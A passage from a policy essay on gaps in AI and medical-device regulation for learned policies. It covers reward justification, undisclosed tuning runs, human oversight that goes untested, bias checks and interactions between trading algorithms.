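None of these laws clearly requires a developer to justify the reward. The AI Act comes closest, because the technical file for a high-risk system must state "what the system is designed to optimise for" and give the reasons for the main design choices. A developer could arguably meet this requirement by writing "survival, with smaller bonuses for better blood pressure". It would not clearly have to show that the bonuses can't outweigh a death, or that different weights would lead to the same policy. The file is for regulators, so the doctors who use the policy may never see it.

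None of these laws plainly requires a developer to disclose how many reward functions, algorithms and random starting points it tried, even though the best of many attempts can look good by chance. Medical device law requires clinical evidence, but not always a randomised trial.

The AI Act's rules on human oversight have a similar gap. Developers must make it possible for people to notice and override bad outputs, and deployers must appoint competent people to do it. Neither has an explicit duty to test those people by planting errors and measuring how many they catch. A company could satisfy the wording of the Act with a stop button and a training course, without knowing whether its staff would have accepted the fatal dose.

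A deployer may also fail to check whether a policy treats people unequally. The European Union's Digital Omnibus lets deployers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias when strictly necessary, but this permission does not oblige them to look. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but they may never see how the policy treats people in a particular hospital or bank.

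Each trading firm tests its own algorithm, but no regulator has a clear duty to test how different firms' learned policies behave together. The firms would struggle to run such tests themselves, because they would have to show their policies to competitors.
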